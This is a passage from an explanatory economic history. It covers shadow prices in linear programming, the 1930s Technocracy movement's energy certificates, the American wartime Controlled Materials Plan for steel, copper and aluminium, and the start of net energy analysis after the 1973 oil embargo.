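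The method, now called linear programming, also gives each scarce resource a shadow price, the extra benefit that one more unit of it would make possible. A smaller example makes it easier to see where these values come from. Suppose that a workshop can do two kinds of job:

- Job A yields 3 units of benefit and needs 1 megawatt-hour (MWh) of electricity and 2 machine-hours.
- Job B yields 2 units of benefit and needs 1 MWh and 1 machine-hour.

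The workshop has 100 MWh and 150 machine-hours. If it does *a* jobs of type A and *b* of type B, it has to stay within two limits:

a + b ≤ 100 (electricity)

2a + b ≤ 150 (machine time)

Doing only A would use up the machine time after 75 jobs and yield 225. Doing only B would use up the electricity after 100 jobs and yield 200. The best plan is 50 of each, which uses up both resources and yields 250.

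Now give the workshop one more MWh. It can drop one job A, which frees another MWh and 2 machine-hours, and do two more of job B. It loses 3 and gains 4, so the extra MWh is worth 1. With one more machine-hour instead, it can replace a job B with a job A and again gain 1. Algebra gives the same answer. If a MWh is worth *p* and a machine-hour *q*, the inputs to each job must be worth exactly what the job yields:

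p + 2q = 3

p + q = 2

The solution is p = 1 and q = 1. At these values the workshop's 100 MWh and 150 machine-hours are together worth 250, the same as the total benefit.

If the workshop acquires more machines and has 210 machine-hours, it can do 100 of job A, which yields 300 and leaves 10 machine-hours idle. Another MWh would allow one more job A, so it is worth 3. Another machine-hour is worth nothing. If the workshop had only 90 machine-hours, it would do 90 of job B and have electricity left over, so an extra MWh would be worth nothing.

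| Machine-hours available | Best plan | Total benefit | Value of one more MWh | Value of one more machine-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 90 of B | 180 | 0 | 2 |
| 150 | 50 of A, 50 of B | 250 | 1 | 1 |
| 210 | 100 of A | 300 | 3 | 0 |

A MWh is physically the same in every row, but its value ranges from 0 to 3 depending on how many machines are available, so no fixed energy price can be right in all three rows. A planner who counted only energy would always choose job A, since both jobs use 1 MWh and A yields more. That works with 210 machine-hours, but with 150 it produces 225 instead of 250 and leaves a quarter of the electricity unused.

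Cockshott applies the method to a choice much like the one Mises described. An imaginary country can get electricity from windmills or from dams that flood fertile valleys, and it aims to produce three units of food for every unit of energy its households use. With 104,000 workers, the best plan has no dams. With 52,000 it has one, and with 50,000 it has two, because the country no longer has enough workers to farm all the valleys and build the farm machinery. Cockshott lists six machines per windmill, but his published results fit a requirement of four. With six, the exact plans change, but dams still become the better choice as the workforce shrinks.

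This refutes Mises's claim that no one can choose rationally between methods of production without market prices. If planners know the goal, the available resources and what each method requires, they can calculate the best plan from physical quantities alone. But Kantorovich's method does not supply the goal. Someone has to decide that job A is worth 3 and job B is worth 2, or that the country should produce three units of food for each unit of energy. If job A heats homes and job B makes medicine, people may reasonably disagree about those numbers, and Neurath's objection still applies.

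### Hayek on scattered knowledge

Kantorovich's work remained unknown outside the Soviet Union until the late 1950s. Friedrich Hayek, an Austrian economist who built on Mises's argument, reached a similar conclusion about value in a 1945 essay. He wrote that using resources well requires a numerical index for each one. In a passage that Greenwood quotes, he said this index "cannot be derived from any property possessed by that particular thing". It has to reflect how important the resource is given everything else that people have and want. Energy content is the kind of property Hayek ruled out, because an engineer can measure it without knowing anything about the rest of the economy.

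Hayek's larger argument was about where planners would get their data. The workshop example assumes 150 machine-hours. In a real factory, the foreman may be the only person who knows that a bearing is wearing out and that next week's figure will be 120. Millions of people know such facts, which change constantly, and some of their knowledge is practical skill that they could not write down. A price lets other people respond to these facts without learning them. If a mine floods and copper becomes more expensive, a distant manufacturer will use less copper without hearing about the flood.

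Cottrell and Cockshott argue that modern computers make the calculations for a planned economy feasible. Lavoie argues that planners cannot write down the correct equations in the first place, and that this was always a bigger problem than solving them. Since 1945 the planners' case has become somewhat stronger, at least for anything that a meter can record. A utility can now read a factory's electricity use every few minutes, though the reading does not show how badly the factory needs the electricity.

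## Technocracy and the energy certificate, 1932 to 1940

While European economists argued about whether planners could do without prices, an American movement called the Technocrats drew up a plan to abolish them across North America. They proposed to give every adult an equal share of the energy available for consumption, and to charge for shoes or a train journey according to the energy needed to provide them.

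### The survey at Columbia

Howard Scott, who called himself an engineer, led the movement. In 1920 he ran a small New York group called the Technical Alliance, which listed the economist Thorstein Veblen as a member. Veblen thought engineers could run industry better than businessmen, who held back output to keep prices profitable. Scott claimed to have developed his ideas independently. Temple (1944), a socialist critic, accepted that this might be true but considered Scott's theories a crude version of Veblen's.

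The Alliance broke up in 1921. About nine years later Walter Rautenstrauch, a professor of industrial engineering at Columbia University, gave Scott a room there for a survey of North American industry. Scott's colleagues included the geophysicist M. King Hubbert, later known for forecasting the peak of oil production. Unemployed draftsmen drew charts of each industry's output, employment and energy use over the previous century. By August 1932 they had finished about 150 of a planned 3,000, according to *The Technocrats 1919-1967* (Adair, 1970). According to TIME's *Science* column that December, charts of only about 50 industries were ready for display, and Scott's staff said some 300 others were too significant to reveal.

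The Technocrats' headline claim from the survey was that American machinery had a capacity of a billion horsepower and did the work of ten billion men. They counted a man's eight-hour day as 1.5 million foot-pounds, or a little over half a kilowatt-hour. A one-horsepower engine does about ten times as much in eight hours, so the claim holds only if every engine in the country runs at full power for the full eight hours. The Technocrats themselves put the output of a typical power station at about 30% of its capacity. At that rate, the machinery would do the work of three billion men.

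The Technocrats also claimed that six million men would have been needed to cultivate the 1929 wheat crop by the methods of 1830, while 4,000 could have planted it with the best equipment. The second figure seems to include only the people in the fields, not those who built the tractors and refined their fuel. Podolinsky had left the same kind of input out of his farm accounts fifty years earlier.

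### Machines without customers

The Technocrats used these figures to explain the Depression. The *Technocracy Study Course* (1934), a set of 22 lessons from Scott's organisation, Technocracy Inc., became the movement's textbook, with much of it credited to Hubbert. The *Study Course* argues that producing more had once required more hours of work, so wages rose with output and people could buy what they made. In its account, machines were now increasing output while reducing the hours, and a system that paid people for their hours could no longer distribute the goods.

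Suppose a mill with 100 weavers buys machines that let 20 of them weave the same amount of cloth, cutting its wage bill by four-fifths. If the other 80 find no work, they stop buying cloth, the mill cuts production, and more people lose their jobs while the looms stand idle. The Technocrats thought large companies made this worse, because thousands of small workshops would rarely all close at once, but a dozen big firms under the same financial pressures might well.

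This was a reasonable description of 1932, when factories stood idle and their former workers went without the goods they had made. It is less convincing as an explanation. The mill could lower its price, leaving its customers with more money for other goods, and the makers of those goods could hire weavers. The Technocrats replied that machines were now eliminating jobs faster than new industries created them. But the estimates that Adair quotes put American unemployment at 3.25 to 4 million in March 1930 and 11.25 to 12.5 million two years later. Machinery could not have improved enough in two years to account for that.

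Idle equipment was also weaker evidence of hidden abundance than the Technocrats believed. The *Study Course* notes that the busiest long-distance telephone lines carried conversations for only four hours in 24, about 17% of their capacity. Much of the idle time was at night, when few people wanted to make a call.

### How the certificate would have worked

The Technocrats wanted a single organisation to run the whole continent's industry. Its governing board, the Continental Control, would have about 100 members, most of them the heads of industries and services such as steel, farming and public health. Every two years it would work through the following steps:

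1. Estimate how much energy the continent could afford to use in the period.
2. Deduct the energy needed to run, repair and expand industry, and to provide public services such as schools, hospitals and local transport.
3. Divide the rest equally among all adults over 25. Younger people would receive a maintenance allowance.
4. Charge for each good according to its energy cost, which is the energy a factory used in a given time divided by the number of goods it made.
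5. Cancel whatever people had not spent by the end of the period, and start again.

The deductions strongly affect how much each adult can spend. Suppose ten adults live on an island that can use 100 units of energy. Running and repairing its equipment takes 30, public services take 25 and new equipment takes 15. That leaves 30, so each adult can spend 3. If the board allotted only 5 to new equipment, each adult could spend 4, a third more.

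Technocracy Inc. gave an example in which each person receives 100,000 kilocalories a day. That is 116 kilowatt-hours, about four times the daily electricity use of an average American home today. The allowance would have to cover the energy used to make a person's food and clothes as well as any fuel they burned at home.

Under the Technocrats' plan, men and women would receive the same income, whatever their job. They would work from age 25 to 45 and keep the full income for life. Unlike Podolinsky, the Technocrats left human work out of the calculation because it came to less than 2% of the energy used.

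The share would take the form of energy certificates, slips of paper that only the named holder could use. The Technocrats rejected ordinary money for several reasons. If a government issued $200 billion to buy $200 billion of goods, prices might change before people had spent it. Some people would save their money, leaving goods unsold, and factories would cut production. Others would lose theirs to thieves or sharper traders, and the winners could eventually buy control of the system. A personal entitlement that expired would prevent all of this. It would also prevent a father from giving part of his share to his son, or a couple from saving for ten years to make one long journey.

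### Buying a pair of shoes

Fezer (1938), in *The Energy Certificate*, a pamphlet for the movement, describes a specimen certificate in detail. Its imaginary holder has 13,090 units left and buys a pair of shoes for 23. The recording machine subtracts one from the other and prints the new balance, 13,067, on the next certificate in the booklet. The shop keeps the used one, which records:

- the holder's sex, age group and registration number, which includes a code for the region of birth (here the one containing St Louis)
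- the region where he lives (the one containing Cleveland)
- his job, as number 11 of the 22 men who operate the blowing engines in a particular blast-furnace department
- the balance before the purchase and the cost of the shoes
- the shoes themselves, a pair of men's low shoes in size 11, width E, with their shape and style
- the time, five past nine in the evening on the 205th day of the year, and the machine that registered the sale
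- the holder's signature.

All these records would go to a central office. Fezer presented this as an advantage because factories would know at once what to make, and added that "an individual's movements may be traced by his purchases across the Continent".

Central planners would need to know how many size 11 shoes people were buying, since no price would rise when stocks ran low. They would not need to know who had bought them, because a shop can count its sales without taking names. The rule against transfers does require the shop to check that buyers are spending their own balances, but it could delete the description of the shoes from the buyer's record as soon as it had counted the sale. The design instead permanently linked each purchase to its buyer. The *Study Course* lists a record of each individual's consumption, along with a description of the individual, among the system's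 basic requirements. It does not specify in that list who would be barred from seeing the records.

### When something other than energy is scarce

For a buyer, the Technocrats' energy units would have worked as prices, although the movement insisted that they measured physical cost and had nothing to do with value. If a pair of shoes costs 23 units and a railway journey costs 46, someone who takes the journey gives up two pairs of shoes, which is a relative price. American Heritage's *Howard Scott and His Technocratic Utopia* makes the same objection and adds that the energy involved in services would be hard to measure. A different kind of price might still be an improvement, so the important question is whether energy cost would be a good one.

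According to the *Study Course*, the energy cost of a good can change only if the process of making it changes. In one example, it compares three car tyres and prefers the one that uses the least energy per thousand miles. The amounts of rubber in the table below are assumptions added for illustration.

| Life of tyre (miles) | Energy cost | Energy per 1,000 miles | Rubber (kg) | Rubber per 1,000 miles (kg) |
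|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 100 | 5 | 5 | 0.25 |
| 30,000 | 120 | 4 | 6 | 0.20 |
| 100,000 | 600 | 6 | 10 | 0.10 |

Judged by energy alone, the 30,000-mile tyre is best. But if rubber runs short, the 100,000-mile tyre provides twice as much driving from the same amount of rubber, and the country would do better to accept the higher energy use. The energy figures would not reflect the shortage. Engineers could notice it and order the longer-lasting tyre, but they would then have to decide how much extra energy a kilogram of rubber was worth. Mises had raised this problem in 1920, and Kantorovich's shadow prices, which could have helped to solve it, did not appear until 1939.

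Skilled labour presents the same difficulty. A piano lesson uses almost no energy, so if it were priced by energy it would be nearly free, and far more pupils would want lessons than teachers could see. Energy accounting would also misprice crowded services. Suppose a train uses 1,000 units of energy on every trip. Each passenger's share falls from 100 units when there are ten passengers to 10 units when there are 100. Charging people their share would make the packed evening train cheap and the nearly empty midday train expensive, when a sensible railway would want to do the opposite.

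The certificate also had no way to allocate a good when demand exceeded supply. If factories made 1,000 bicycles at 400 units each, and 1,500 people wanted one and could afford it, the cost would stay at 400 because the production process had not changed. The shop would have to serve whoever came first, hold a lottery or let an official choose. If the board charged 600 to shorten the queue, the charge would no longer equal the bicycle's energy cost. The continent's energy accounts could balance even while 500 people went without bicycles and unwanted lamps filled a warehouse.

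The Technocrats' answer was to make more bicycles. This would have been sensible if the factory had spare machines, steel and workers, and the factory could then have used the sales records to decide how many to make. Much of American industry had such spare capacity in 1933. The scheme would have been least useful when industry was busy and making more of one thing meant making less of another.

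Fezer seems to have accepted part of this. He remarked in passing that the certificate was "not applicable to any society operating under scarcity conditions", or to a region that depended too heavily on others for energy and materials. He argued that North America had left scarcity behind and that goods could become like air, which nobody buys or sells because there is plenty. He dismissed Soddy's monetary reforms on the same grounds, since they still assumed that goods had a value.

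The comparison with air undermines the case for the certificate, because nobody needs a ration of air. If shoes and bicycles were as plentiful, people could take what they wanted, and the certificates would be useful only for keeping count. If they were not, a ration would be useful, but the energy needed to make a good would be a poor guide to how much of the ration it should use up. The design fits one situation well, in which only energy is scarce, because the energy a good requires is then its opportunity cost. The Technocrats never showed that North America was in that situation. They expected the typical share to be larger than people could conveniently spend, which suggests that they did not think energy was scarce.

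### Government by appointment

Each person's share would depend on how much energy the Continental Control set aside for new plant. On the island, that decision changed each person's income by a third. It is a choice between consuming now and consuming later, and an engineer cannot settle it by calculation. An engineer can say what it will take to build a dam and how much power it will produce, but not whether people should go without new clothes for two years to have it.

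Technocracy's design had no elections and gave the people no say. Superiors would appoint and promote everyone below them. When the head of an industry retired, a board called the Continental Control would choose a successor from candidates nominated by that industry's senior officers. The board would also choose one of its own members as Continental Director, the chief executive. The Director would normally serve until retirement, and only a two-thirds majority of the board could overrule or remove him. Neurath's planners, by contrast, were to put several complete plans before the people's representatives.

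The *Study Course* used the Bell telephone system as its model. Bell had 300,000 employees, appointed people for their competence, and could connect a call across the continent within a minute or two. The comparison has the same weakness as Neurath's battleship, because a continent lacks the single agreed purpose of a telephone company.

The movement held that people would govern through their purchases. Technocracy Inc.'s *Energy Accounting* (1955), a later restatement, says that "the only real vote is purchasing power". Equal shares would have given everyone the same number of these votes, which no market does. But while people could influence what the factories made next by choosing among the goods on offer, they could not use their certificates to ask for fewer factories, a shorter working life or a different Director.

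Work would raise a similar problem, because everyone would receive the same income and the organisation could not pay people more to work at a hot and dangerous blast furnace. It might offer shorter hours or appeal to their sense of duty, but otherwise it would have to assign them. The plan in the *Study Course* was to put the right person in each job, and it left little room for people who disagreed about where they belonged.

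### Seven months of fame

Scott presented the survey's early findings to the American Statistical Association on 15 June 1932. Newspapers took up the story in August, and by December Technocracy was a national craze. A Californian publisher sold 10,000 copies of a pamphlet in two days and another 40,000 within two weeks. People wanted to hear from somebody who seemed to have an explanation, because the banking system was close to collapse and Franklin Roosevelt, who had defeated Herbert Hoover in the presidential election, would not take office until March.

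They also began to ask who Scott was. According to the TIME report in December, none of the editors and businessmen he had impressed could say for certain where he had trained or for whom he had worked. In 1918 he had worked in a cement-pouring gang at Muscle Shoals, the Alabama site that Ford later tried to take over, and after the war he had run a small business that made floor polish. He told friends that he had played football for Notre Dame and won the most important game of the year in its last minute.

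On 13 January 1933 Scott tried to answer his critics in a speech at the Hotel Pierre in New York, before 400 guests and a national radio audience. He rambled and clarified little. Columbia's president soon declared that the university had no more to do with Technocracy than with the fourth dimension, according to TIME's *Science* column that month. By then it was known that $5,700 a month in unemployment relief was paying for the survey. On 24 January newspapers reported that Rautenstrauch and three other leading members had resigned. Four days later Science News reported in *Organized Engineers Repudiate Technocracy* (1933) that engineers, the profession Scott wanted to put in charge, had rejected him.

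The movement then split. Scott's Technocracy Inc. waited for the price system to collapse, while the rival Continental Committee on Technocracy worked for reforms and allied with other groups. The Committee claimed 250,000 members in May 1933, which Adair considers inflated, and it dissolved into other movements within a few years. Technocracy Inc. survived and grew, especially in western Canada and on the Pacific coast. Scott spoke in 64 places on his 1937 tour, and 2,500 people came to hear him in Calgary. Adair concludes that Technocracy's membership probably peaked between 1938 and 1940, although most histories treat the movement as finished by 1933.

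### Why it never came to power

Scott's doubtful past and poor speech help to explain why the craze ended so abruptly, but they were probably not the whole cause, because the press had already begun to turn. In a count that Adair reproduces, the New York Times published six articles in favour of Technocracy and eight against it in the week that ended the day after the speech, then three in favour and eleven against the following week. The break with Columbia did lasting damage, since the university's name had been the main reason to take the charts seriously. Technocracy Inc. still recruited thousands of people later in the decade under Scott's leadership.

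The New Deal, Roosevelt's programme of relief and reform, came too late to explain Technocracy's collapse in January 1933, though it is sometimes said to have made the movement unnecessary. It probably made a second wave of mass enthusiasm less likely, and it absorbed much of the Continental Committee's effort. In 1934 the Committee sought federal money for a survey of what American industry could produce, and the Committee's director went to work on the project for $45 a week.

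The lack of any route to power seems a better explanation for the long run. Scott told his audience at the Hotel Pierre that "Technocracy has no theory of the assumption of power". He expected the price system to collapse by itself and his trained followers to step in. In 1935 his organisation's policy was to expel members who involved it in politics. That year Scott moved the predicted date of the collapse from 1940 to 1937, and in 1936 the movement went back to predicting it for some time before 1940. The dates passed without a collapse, and the movement had given members little to do except study, recruit and wait.

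Akin (1977), in *Technocracy and the American dream*, the standard history, attributes the movement's decline to its failure to reconcile rule by technicians with democracy. This explanation fits well because the Technocrats despised elections and so had little chance of winning one. They also rejected revolution, or at least refused to discuss it.

Technocracy Inc. probably failed much more because it had no party or candidates than because of the flaws in the energy certificate. Voters do not usually reject a party over a technical flaw such as ignoring the scarcity of rubber. In Alberta, the Social Credit movement had an economic theory that many people found just as strange, but it ran candidates as a party and won the 1935 election.

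No government ever issued energy certificates, so we can learn a good deal from Technocracy's history about how not to seek power, but almost nothing about how the certificates would have worked in practice. Nobody found out whether clerks could keep up-to-date records of the energy used to make every product on a continent, a task that engineers attempted for broad groups of goods in the 1970s, or whether people would do their jobs for an income they received anyway. The case against pricing goods by their energy rests on reasoning, and it would be just as strong if Scott had been an excellent engineer and speaker. It also doesn't apply to the other half of the scheme, the equal ration that people may not sell or save. A government can ration petrol this way without calculating the energy used to make other goods.

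## Wartime rationing of steel, copper and aluminium, 1941 to 1945

In September 1942 the United States government decided to ration petrol nationwide. The main aim was to save rubber by reducing tyre wear, according to *Full Tide of War*, part of an official history from 1946. The government's most ambitious rationing, however, applied to factories. Under the Controlled Materials Plan, which became compulsory in July 1943 and lasted until the end of the war, a manufacturer needed a numbered allotment to buy steel, copper or aluminium from a mill. Unlike the energy certificate, this scheme operated at full scale, and officials kept detailed figures on it.

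### How the top priority lost its meaning

The government first tried to direct materials with priority ratings, which it began attaching to special military orders in the summer of 1940. *Defensive War*, an earlier part of the same history, describes three classes of rating, A, B and C, each with ten grades. A manufacturer had to fill A-1 orders before A-2 orders, and so on down the list. A rating gave its holder a place in the queue but did not specify how much material the holder could have, and it never expired.

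Orders rated A-1, the highest priority, soon filled the queue for two reasons. Landon-Lane and Rockoff (1996), in *The Paradox of Planning*, point out that nobody could blame an official for a late project if he had given it the highest rating. Contractors could also rate their own orders to suppliers, and they chose A-1. Suppose a mill can roll 100 tonnes of steel a month, and ten contractors each hold a valid A-1 order for 20 tonnes that month. The orders total 200 tonnes, twice what the mill can make.

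In November 1941 officials split A-1 into ten new grades, from A-1-a to A-1-j, and they later added AA and AAA above them. The new grades could help only for a while, because officials and contractors still had the same reasons to ask for the highest one. The ratings' loss of meaning is called priority inflation. By 1942 a high rating had become, in a phrase of the time, a "hunting license" for materials.

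The attack on Pearl Harbor made the problem much worse. In January 1942 President Roosevelt created the War Production Board to direct the industrial effort, under Donald Nelson, an executive from the retailer Sears. Nelson let the army and navy keep placing their own contracts and assigning ratings to them. Congress had given the two services almost unlimited money. In the first six months of 1942 the government's buyers placed over $100 billion of contracts, more than the American economy had produced in its best previous year.

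Programmes then took materials from one another. Locomotive factories switched to making tanks even though the country needed locomotives more. Some shipyards held steel they could not use for 18 months, while the navy urgently needed escort vessels to fight submarines. In June 1942 manufacturers sent Washington as many as 130,000 applications for priority in one week.

The Board's first remedy was the Production Requirements Plan, which it made compulsory that summer for about 30,000 plants in the metal industries. Each plant reported its orders, their ratings, its stocks and the materials it expected to need. The Board added up the reports, compared the totals with national supply and told each plant how much of each metal it could buy in the next three months. The advantage over separate controls on each metal was that if the Board had to cut a plant's copper, it could also cut the steel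 that the plant could no longer use. The Board also found large excess stocks through the reports.

But the plan required officials in Washington to judge the needs of every plant. A company that made bearings often did not know whether they would end up in a bomber or a farm machine, so it could not say how urgent its work was. Critics added that a plant making a vital bombsight part might have to close if its form went missing. Landon-Lane and Rockoff cite an early study that blamed the failure on too few staff, too little time to organise them and opposition within the Board. The army also objected, partly because the plan would have replaced the military's own priority system. The plan was abandoned too soon for anyone to know whether more staff and cooperation would have saved it.

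### How the Controlled Materials Plan worked

Ferdinand Eberstadt, an investment banker who had joined the Board, led the design of a replacement. He drew on Britain's system of steel allocation and on a proposal by car industry engineers to give each main contractor warrants for the materials its contracts required. The Board announced the Controlled Materials Plan in November 1942 and started it on a trial basis in April 1943. Every three months it followed these steps:

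1. "Claimant agencies", such as the War Department, the Navy and the Maritime Commission, stated how much of each metal their programmes needed. There were seven at first and later 13.
2. The Board compared the total with the supply it expected.
3. Its Requirements Committee, on which the agencies had seats, divided the supply among them. The chairman had the final say over the committee's decisions.
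4. Each agency adjusted its programmes to fit its allotment.
5. It then divided the allotment among its main contractors. Each share carried a number, in effect a ration ticket, which identified the programme and the month.
6. Contractors passed tickets on to their subcontractors, who sent them with their orders to the mills. The mills honoured them.
7. The mills reported their shipments to the Board.
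8. Anyone who cheated committed a crime and faced a $10,000 fine, a year in prison, or both.

The agencies based their requests on bills of materials, which listed everything that went into a product. The War Production Board's *Controlled Materials Plan* (1942) gives the example of piston rings for a six-cylinder engine. With two rings on each piston, the manufacturer had to list 12 rings and the total weight of metal needed to make them, including what became scrap. If asked, it also had to state how many months before the engine's completion it needed the metal. Some products, such as bolts and electric motors, went to so many customers that tracing them through individual contracts was impractical, so the Board allotted metal directly to their makers.

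Unlike a priority rating, a ticket was for a definite amount. An official could give every shipyard an A-1 rating, but each tonne he allotted to one yard left a tonne less for the others. In the example of the mill, the ten contractors would have had tickets for 100 tonnes between them, and each would have known in advance how much to expect. Gropman (1996), in *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II*, adds that priority ratings no longer affected deliveries of the three metals. Once the committee had approved a programme, its tickets counted the same as any other programme's.

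The agencies still had good reason to exaggerate when they stated their needs, much as data centre developers now file speculative requests for grid connections. They expected the Board to cut whatever they asked for. Landon-Lane and Rockoff reproduce the Board's figures for the last quarter of 1943:

| Metal | Requested by agencies | Estimated supply | Allotted to agencies | Issued to main contractors |
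|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon steel (million short tons) | 19.60 | 15.38 | 16.70 | 15.89 |
| Alloy steel (million short tons) | 2.94 | 2.41 | 2.61 | 2.42 |
| Copper (million pounds) | 450 | 345 | 364 | 331 |
| Aluminium (million pounds) | 803 | 782 | 728 | 686 |

For carbon steel, by far the largest item, requests exceeded supply by 27.5%. The War Production Board allotted 85% of what the agencies had asked for, which was still 8.6% more than the estimated supply. It did this deliberately because, as its *War Production in 1944* (1945) explains, some allotments always went unused, whether because a factory lacked workers or because a military programme changed. The agencies then issued allotments to their contractors for only 3.3% more carbon steel than the estimated supply.

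Some agencies got round the limits. The office that distributed certain aluminium parts to aircraft factories seems to have kept what one early study called a "double set of books". According to Landon-Lane and Rockoff's reading of that study, the office overstated its needs, received less than it asked for and carried on without cutting aircraft production. It took two quarters to make the reported figures accurate.

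The plan also did little for a shipyard that had enough steel but no valves. Manufacturers still supplied components such as valves, motors and pumps according to the old priority ratings, and a manufacturer with too many orders of the same rating had to fill them by date. The navy might therefore receive electrical equipment for ships a year from launching while the army waited for something it needed at once. In February 1943 the Board began approving delivery schedules for the scarcest components under a separate system.

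### Did the plan raise production?

The case for the plan begins with American munitions output, which grew from $31.6 billion in 1942 to $56.4 billion in 1943, measured at 1943 prices. In 1951 the writer Eliot Janeway credited the plan with this increase, and most historians followed him. An official army history compared the plan's launch to D-Day, and the historian Alan Milward suggested that without the plan there would not have been enough steel for landing craft. It was plausible that the plan raised output, because a manufacturer who trusts the ration has less reason to hoard, and an agency that cuts an impossible programme frees workers and machines for work that can be completed. Gropman, who is otherwise critical of Nelson's Board, judges that the plan worked well for controlling what factories built and when, though it took up many thousands of people and much time.

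Rockoff had once accepted the usual view, but he and Landon-Lane used monthly and quarterly figures to show that most of the growth came before the plan. When the plan became compulsory in July 1943, munitions output had already reached 86% of its wartime peak. A separate estimate by the economist Simon Kuznets, which allows for inefficiency in the new war factories, rose by only 2.3% between the second and fourth quarters of 1943. Landon-Lane and Rockoff also searched the monthly figures for sudden changes in the growth of total munitions output. They found that growth sped up in January 1942, just after Pearl Harbor, and slowed in December 1943, with no break in between.

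The plan may have helped factories use metal and labour better. Munitions output per tonne of steel rose a little after the plan began, but it had been rising before. In the Maritime Commission's shipyards, output per hour of work grew by about 12% between July 1943 and the peak a few months later. The plan contributed at most that 12% there, and probably much less, because workers were getting better at building the same ship repeatedly.

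Landon-Lane and Rockoff's own explanation is that building factories and training workers take time, and that the government had made both very profitable. They compare the mobilisation to the California gold rush. After-tax corporate profits, adjusted for inflation, rose by almost half between 1939 and 1942. The aluminium producer Alcoa, which critics had accused of expanding too slowly, tripled its output between 1941 and 1943 once government contracts offered it good profits at little risk.

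This evidence refutes Janeway's claim. A plan that began as a trial in April 1943 cannot have caused most of a rise that was nearly complete by July. Its announcement in November 1942 is unlikely to have had much effect either. Earlier plans had failed, so manufacturers had little reason to trust this one, and those who did expect rationing had a reason to stock up first.

The evidence against a modest benefit is much weaker. In one test, Landon-Lane and Rockoff estimate that the plan raised the growth of munitions output by about 1.2 percentage points a month, after allowing for the number of unemployed workers available. The margin of error is more than five points either way, so the result is compatible with a large benefit, no benefit or considerable harm. The plan might also have prevented a later fall in output. Landon-Lane and Rockoff reply that an economy can usually sustain high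 production once it has reached it, though this is a reasonable assumption rather than a finding.

They also argue that the metals were no longer scarce by the time the plan started. Copper production peaked in June 1943, aluminium in October and steel in March 1944, and they attribute the declines to falling orders. The unused tickets also suggest that the metals were not scarce, since people do not usually waste valuable ration tickets. However, the War Production Board reported that carbon steel was still the main limit on programmes in the first quarter of 1944, and that steel plate was so short that it needed a special quota. The Board was describing its own work, but it was probably not exaggerating the plan's importance, because it also reported that the metals had stopped limiting war production by the next quarter. Steel was probably scarce enough for rationing to matter during the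 plan's first year, though less scarce than the agencies' requests suggested.

Comparing the military programmes with what industry could produce was simpler than the plan and may have done more good. In January 1942 the Board's staff found that the year's programmes came to about $60 billion, while industry could produce an estimated $40 billion. Industry eventually beat the estimate by about 10%, but the programmes were still far too large. The army cut its own from $62 billion in February to $31 billion in November. *Full Tide of War* treats such cuts as essential, because no system of control can make factories produce more than their capacity. Most of the cuts came before the plan, so the monthly figures are not evidence against their value. The staff made the comparison in dollars because they could learn little from the combined weight of goods as different as tanks and boots.

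### What made it workable

Whatever its effect on output, the Controlled Materials Plan ran until the end of the war, in large part because its scope was narrow. The Production Requirements Plan, which lasted only a few quarters, had covered a long list of materials, including many chemicals, and had set each plant's purchases centrally. Landon-Lane and Rockoff therefore see the newer plan as a retreat from detailed control, although historians often describe it as the high point of American central planning.

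Rationing steel, copper and aluminium was enough to control the production of munitions and other metal goods, which depended on them. The Board called the three metals "common denominators" but kept a separate account for each, as Neurath had recommended, and never added them together. The accounts also had to be subdivided, because a shipyard cannot build a hull from steel wire. Gropman counts 13 categories of carbon steel, ten of alloy steel and 21 of aluminium.

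The Board could steer production by rationing metals only while metals were the main constraint. By the second quarter of 1944, production was limited by labour and certain components instead. The shadow price of steel had fallen close to zero, meaning that an extra tonne would have added little to the war effort. Demand for steel rose again late that year, when heavy fighting in Europe increased the need for ammunition, and the Board was glad it had kept the plan in place.

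Enforcement was easier because relatively few mills produced the metal, while tens of thousands of companies used it. Officials could compare the tickets with the shipments at the mills without inspecting every workshop. Small users still created most of the work, and in late 1943, 85% of the paperwork for steel went into distributing 10% of the steel. The Board reduced applications from 210,000 to 120,000 a year by simplifying the procedure.

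Almost everyone also agreed that the goal was to win the war, which narrowed the arguments but did not end them. The army's supply chiefs opposed making new farm machinery and even spare parts for coal-mining equipment, which Nelson thought the war effort needed. When the plan was announced, the Office of War Information's *Victory* (1942) emphasised that it would allot metal to civilians as well as the military. In 1944 the Office of Civilian Requirements received less than 1.5% of the carbon steel, although railways, farms and housing had separate allotments. People accepted such a division in wartime, and the plan lasted only about two and a half years. It would have been much harder to defend in peacetime, when requests for steel cannot be judged against a single purpose.

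Money remained in use. Neurath had seen war economies as a model for planning without money, but the holder of an American ticket still had to pay for the steel it permitted them to buy. Officials held the price of steel down, so it did not reflect how scarce steel was, and the tickets limited demand instead. Companies could still make most other decisions by comparing costs in dollars. A contractor could work out whether a new machine would save enough labour to be worth buying without asking the Board. The plan avoided most of the problem that Mises had posed because it replaced prices only in deciding who could buy three metals.

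Finally, the Board left the details to others. It set the navy's total, the navy decided how much steel to spend on destroyers, and the shipyard decided how much to pass on to the company that made the boilers. Each knew things that Board officials could not have learned in time, which was Hayek's point about scattered knowledge. Delegation also gave the military and its largest contractors more power over everyone else, and the historian Paul Koistinen, whom Gropman cites, criticises the plan for strengthening their hold on the economy. About 100 giant companies received the great majority of war contracts and chose their own subcontractors, and many small firms went bankrupt because they could not get materials.

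## Net energy analysis and tests of an energy theory of value, 1973 to 1984

In October 1973 Arab oil producers stopped shipping oil to the United States, and within a few months the world price had roughly quadrupled. American officials turned to alternatives such as oil shale, solar power and more nuclear plants. All of these take energy to build and run, and a company that burns a barrel of oil to extract a barrel adds nothing to the supply. Net energy is the energy a source delivers minus the energy spent to obtain and deliver it. At the end of 1974 Congress told officials to consider net energy when they chose which energy research to fund. This brought energy accounting into American law about forty years after the craze for Technocracy.

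### Odum and the oil embargo

Howard Odum, an ecologist at the University of Florida, brought the idea to its widest audience. In 1973 he wrote a paper for the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences that analyzed national economies much as he analyzed forests, as systems that capture and use energy. He argued that the value of an energy source to society is the energy left after subtracting the energy used to obtain it. If a shale deposit holds enough oil for 100 years, but mining, processing and transport use nine units of energy for every ten produced, the deposit will supply the rest of society for only ten years.

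Odum also wrote that even in cities more than half of the useful work comes from sun, wind and water, which nobody pays for. He blamed inflation partly on the growing share of fuel that went into obtaining more fuel. He predicted that solar technology would never be a major substitute for fossil fuels, because it could not compete without using them. That forecast was wrong. A net energy figure describes one design at one date, and manufacturers later learned to make solar panels with far less material and energy.

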